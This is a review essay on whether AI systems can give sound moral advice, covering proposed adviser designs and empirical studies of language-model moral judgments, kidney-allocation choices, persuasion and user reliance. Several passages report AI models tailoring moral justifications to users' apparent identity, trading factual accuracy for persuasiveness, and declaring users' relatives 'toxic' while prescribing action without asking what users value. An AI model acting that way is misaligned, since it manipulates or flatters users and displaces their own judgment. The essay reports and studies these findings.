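In the simplest design, the AI gives its own verdict. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks what such a system should do when the people it affects disagree. If they disagree about a plain fact, such as whether a cinema is open, the AI should look for the truth. If they only want different things, it should look for a fair compromise. But suppose Emma thinks that she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred disagrees. The AI could apply a moral theory, find a compromise, or treat their opinions as evidence about who is right. Robinson points out that none of these is the obvious choice.

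Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed software that applies the user's own values. Someone who cares about the environment may not know what a paper cup is made of, or whether anyone recycles the contents of a particular bin. The advisor would find out and tell them where to throw the cup. Its advice would always have the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". Like Firth's ideal observer, it would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it could give a utilitarian and a religious believer opposite advice. For users who can't state their principles, it would ask about particular cases and work out rules from the answers.

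This advisor could remove many errors, as judged by the user's own values, but it would give a slave owner excellent advice on running a plantation. The user's values also determine which facts it collects, so a user who has never thought about how chickens live might hear nothing about it, even though those facts could change the user's mind. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the advisor could offer a range of ethical criteria to choose from, which would help if users looked at the unfamiliar ones.

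Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. Their example is a surgeon who is woken at 3 a.m. and has a few minutes to decide which patient gets a kidney. Researchers would first ask the public and doctors which features of patients should matter. They would then show participants pairs of patients in which those features conflict, and use machine learning to model each person's choices.

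The researchers would correct for ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and measuring how their choices change. They would correct for confusion by varying how many features participants have to consider at once. They would also hide features that most participants think should not count, such as race, though a postcode can reveal race indirectly. The surgeon could then compare her choice with the one the model predicts she would make if she were informed, unconfused and unbiased, and reconsider if they differ. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg don't claim that the model would reveal what is really right, and they admit they have not tested all of these corrections.

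All three designs need the first two premises. They differ on the other two.

| Design | Whose values must be sound | Why people might accept the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives its own verdict | The AI's | They trust the AI's moral judgment |
| AI applies the user's values | The user's, unless the aim is only to remove errors by the user's own values | They supplied the values |
| AI predicts corrected judgments | Those of the people it models, after correction | They trust the correction |

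### Better facts without agreement

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill largely grant the first two premises in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They accept that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts, such as the effects of legalising euthanasia. They also expect advanced AI to give people far more accurate beliefs and help them avoid plain mistakes in reasoning. But they doubt that most people would come to share a moral view and act on it.

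They think today's agreement is shallower than it looks. People with different values agree about health and wealth because these help with almost any aim. A society that already had plenty of both would have to choose between, say, making lives as pleasant as possible and satisfying people's preferences as fully as possible, and these goals could require very different ways of living.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare moral reflection to a partly random walk. If two people start at the same spot and each take 100 one-metre steps in random directions, they will typically end up about 14 metres apart, and after 10,000 steps about 141 metres apart. More reflection could therefore separate people who now agree. However, the comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place, and an optimist would say that good arguments draw people towards the same moral views.

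If moral realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs because there is a correct view to find. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most people to find that view alien. If moral beliefs always motivate the people who hold them, people may avoid learning a truth that would require them to give something up, much as participants in Dana's experiment did not press the button. Otherwise, people may accept the truth but fail to act on it, like the ethicists who condemned eating meat and ate it anyway.

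If anti-realism is true, what is right might depend on what each person would want after ideal reflection. People would start from different intuitions, and no fact would determine how much weight to give those intuitions compared with a simple theory. Even two people who became utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is and which of countless possible experiences contain the most of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect them to settle on the same answers.

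Many people might not want this kind of advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Someone may buy a friend a birthday present even though they suspect that, after years of reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead.

The optimist can reply that people may be bad at ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that philosophy has made slow progress because human brains are poorly suited to it. They agree that AI will very likely become better at ethical reasoning than any human. Under realism, this is a good reason to expect more accurate moral beliefs, though not to expect people to act on them. It supports the optimist's case much less under anti-realism.

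The optimist's stronger reply is that Moorhouse and MacAskill set a very demanding standard. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a nearly ideal future, but everyday verdicts require much less agreement. On the school board, A supports the tackling ban if it prevents more than 5 injuries, and B supports it if it prevents more than 10. If the true number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, they will disagree only a quarter of the time once they know it. An AI could settle many disputes by supplying such facts, though not those in which the truth falls between people's thresholds.

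### What ratings of moral advice measure

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from *The Ethicist*, the New York Times column that Appiah writes. Participants rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result, along with evidence that larger models match people's moral and political values more closely. It also cites research in which models adapted their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity. An adviser that does this can get high ratings from both liberals and conservatives even if its advice is wrong.

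Comparisons with experts have a similar weakness. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' and non-experts' answers to 196 dilemmas with expert opinions. The models matched the experts' wording much more closely than the non-experts did, but the two groups' answers were about equally close to the experts' in meaning, so the models may have been better mainly at writing like experts.

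Models' performance also depends on whether a dilemma identifies the morally relevant facts, as standard ones do. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) tested six models on standard dilemmas, and they generally did better than non-experts. It also included new cases in which the relevant facts were hidden among irrelevant details, as they usually are for a surgeon or a social worker. On these, several models did significantly worse than people.

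The MoReBench benchmark scores models against lists of considerations that philosophers think a good answer should cover. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that MoReBench underrates the models because it compares their essays with the philosophers' checklists. Zhu and Lazar had models write checklists too.

| | Philosophers' points covered in models' checklists | Score for models' essays |
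|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 84–89% | 68–72% |
| Four small models | 81–86% | 54–58% |

Points found only in the models' checklists also outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. On this evidence, more capable models can list much the same considerations as small ones, but they are better at using them in an answer. However, a small model from 2023 covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, almost as many as the best frontier model. This suggests that the checklist test is easy to pass, perhaps because a long list of general points will match most of what a philosopher wrote. A list also doesn't show how much each point should count.

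### Whether added facts change model verdicts

A good judge should respond to relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) made small edits to people's accounts of everyday conflicts. Models changed their verdict in 11.6 per cent of cases when the narrator added that most people thought the narrator had overreacted. But they also changed it in 8.1 per cent of cases after an irrelevant addition, such as a remark about warm weather. Most of the changes in the overreaction cases may therefore have had little to do with the content of the added sentence.

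More capable models may be less swayed by morally irrelevant material. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Qwen3-4B, a small model, gave a 47 per cent probability to the verdict that the narrator was not at fault. Adding irrelevant material raised this to between 73 and 79 per cent, depending on the material's emotional tone. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict a probability of 87 per cent without the added material and between 84 and 88 per cent with it.

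A model should adjust its moral judgment when a new fact matters. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people think it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones. Four older models rated the two campaigns about equally, so they failed to account for the prisoners' guilt, whereas other models have reacted to irrelevant facts such as the weather. Newer models may well avoid both mistakes. A more informative test would ask a model how many injuries a tackling ban must prevent to be justified, then vary the number prevented and check whether its verdict changes at the threshold it gave.

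### The same patients and different priorities

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the kind of choices that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg wanted to study, and compared their answers with those from earlier studies of people. The models nearly always agreed with people when one patient was better placed in every respect, but often disagreed when the considerations conflicted.

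When choosing who should get a transplant, people generally put a patient's age ahead of drinking habits, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even one who drank heavily and had had cancer, whereas people sometimes made an exception in such cases. When two patients differed only in their number of dependent relatives, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer, while most people chose the one with more. Models also gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to time spent waiting. This fits a finding in the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) that models tend to favour consequentialist judgments.

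The models and the people read the same descriptions, so neither had more information about the patients. Some of the difference in their judgments could still come from different factual beliefs. A respondent may count drinking against a patient because it seems blameworthy, or because it seems likely to ruin the new kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg noticed the same ambiguity in age, which might matter only as a sign of how long the patient will live. The studies also can't show that the models were wrong, since a preference for younger patients isn't correct just because most people hold it.

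Answers varied much more between people than within a single model. In one set of choices, 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of each model's answers. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option. A hospital that consulted one model would therefore repeatedly get the same answer to questions that divide the public.

Dickerson and colleagues trained four models on 3,960 human decisions, and the best predicted 77 per cent of new decisions correctly, up from 58 per cent. This is encouraging for Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's design. But a simple decision tree trained on the same data did slightly better, and the trained models usually chose the coin flip in cases where the person had not.

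Models can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had five people and several models judge 500 short cases. Three frontier models matched the human majority's verdict 88 to 89 per cent of the time. In one case, a driver says he needn't pay a toll because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people who judged it said the theft was irrelevant to the toll, while all the models said the excuse was morally wrong. The difference would matter if the driver had borrowed the car with permission, because his excuse would still be irrelevant but there would be no theft to condemn.

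The human judges often disagreed about reasons too. On everyday wrongs, the principles that two people chose overlapped by 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was slightly lower between a person and a model, at 0.35, and much higher between two frontier models, at 0.69. The models stood out more for their similarity to each other than for their distance from any one person. These figures are rough because there were only five human judges, all from a similar Central European background.

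Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found a similar narrowness in how models explained their judgments of 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum. The ten values that models mentioned most often made up 82 per cent of all the values in their explanations, while people's top ten made up 35 per cent of theirs. Autonomy alone made up 22 per cent for models and 5.5 per cent for people. This is compatible with Zhu and Lazar's results, because a model that can list dozens of considerations may still rely on a few when it has to give a verdict.

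### Whether people accept what an AI tells them

People often accept facts from an AI, even on subjects where they have strong opinions. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

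However, people also seem to accept false claims. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make those claims less accurate. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

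The fourth premise therefore looks plausible, but it helps the argument only if people accept good verdicts more readily than bad ones, since an AI that can persuade someone to give up a conspiracy theory might also persuade them to support a cruel policy.

Users' approval is a poor safeguard against harmful AI advice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. In some, the AI declared a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user cared about. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had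 rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had written for them.

In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai recommend a moral adviser that asks questions and offers arguments users can assess for themselves. If a man tells a friend that it is raining, her belief depends on his reliability, but if he points to the window, she can see the rain. A tired surgeon in the middle of the night may not have time to work through questions and arguments, however, and a user can still find a bad argument convincing.

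### Checking a forecast and checking a weighting

Users can test how well an AI forecasts by waiting to see what happens. If it gives each of 100 curfews an 80 per cent chance of working, about 80 of them should work. AI systems have earned their reputation as forecasters through tests like this.

There is no comparable test of how an AI weighs one value against another. Suppose it advises the surgeon to choose a younger patient over one who has waited longer, because the younger one will gain eight more years of life. The surgeon can eventually find out whether the patient lived that long, but no outcome will show her whether those eight years mattered more than the other patient's wait. The two observers who ranked the irrigation schemes could have identical forecasting records and never agree on which scheme to recommend. An AI's good forecasts are not evidence about its values, though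 a user who has seen a hundred of them may come to trust its values too.

The user can partly check the advice by swapping the order of the patients, or adding a remark about the weather, and seeing whether the advice changes. She can also ask whether the AI's priorities match her own. These checks can expose carelessness or a misunderstanding, but both irrigation observers would pass the first check, and the second assumes that her own priorities are sound. Being glad later that she took the advice isn't reliable evidence that it was good, because the advice may have changed what she cares about.

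An AI can at least give advice that people can test. It could tell the school board how many injuries it expects a tackling ban to prevent, and then tell A and B the thresholds that follow from their own weights, so that neither has to accept the AI's view of how much an injury matters. They could compare the forecast with what happens in schools with and without a ban, and check the thresholds by doing the arithmetic themselves.
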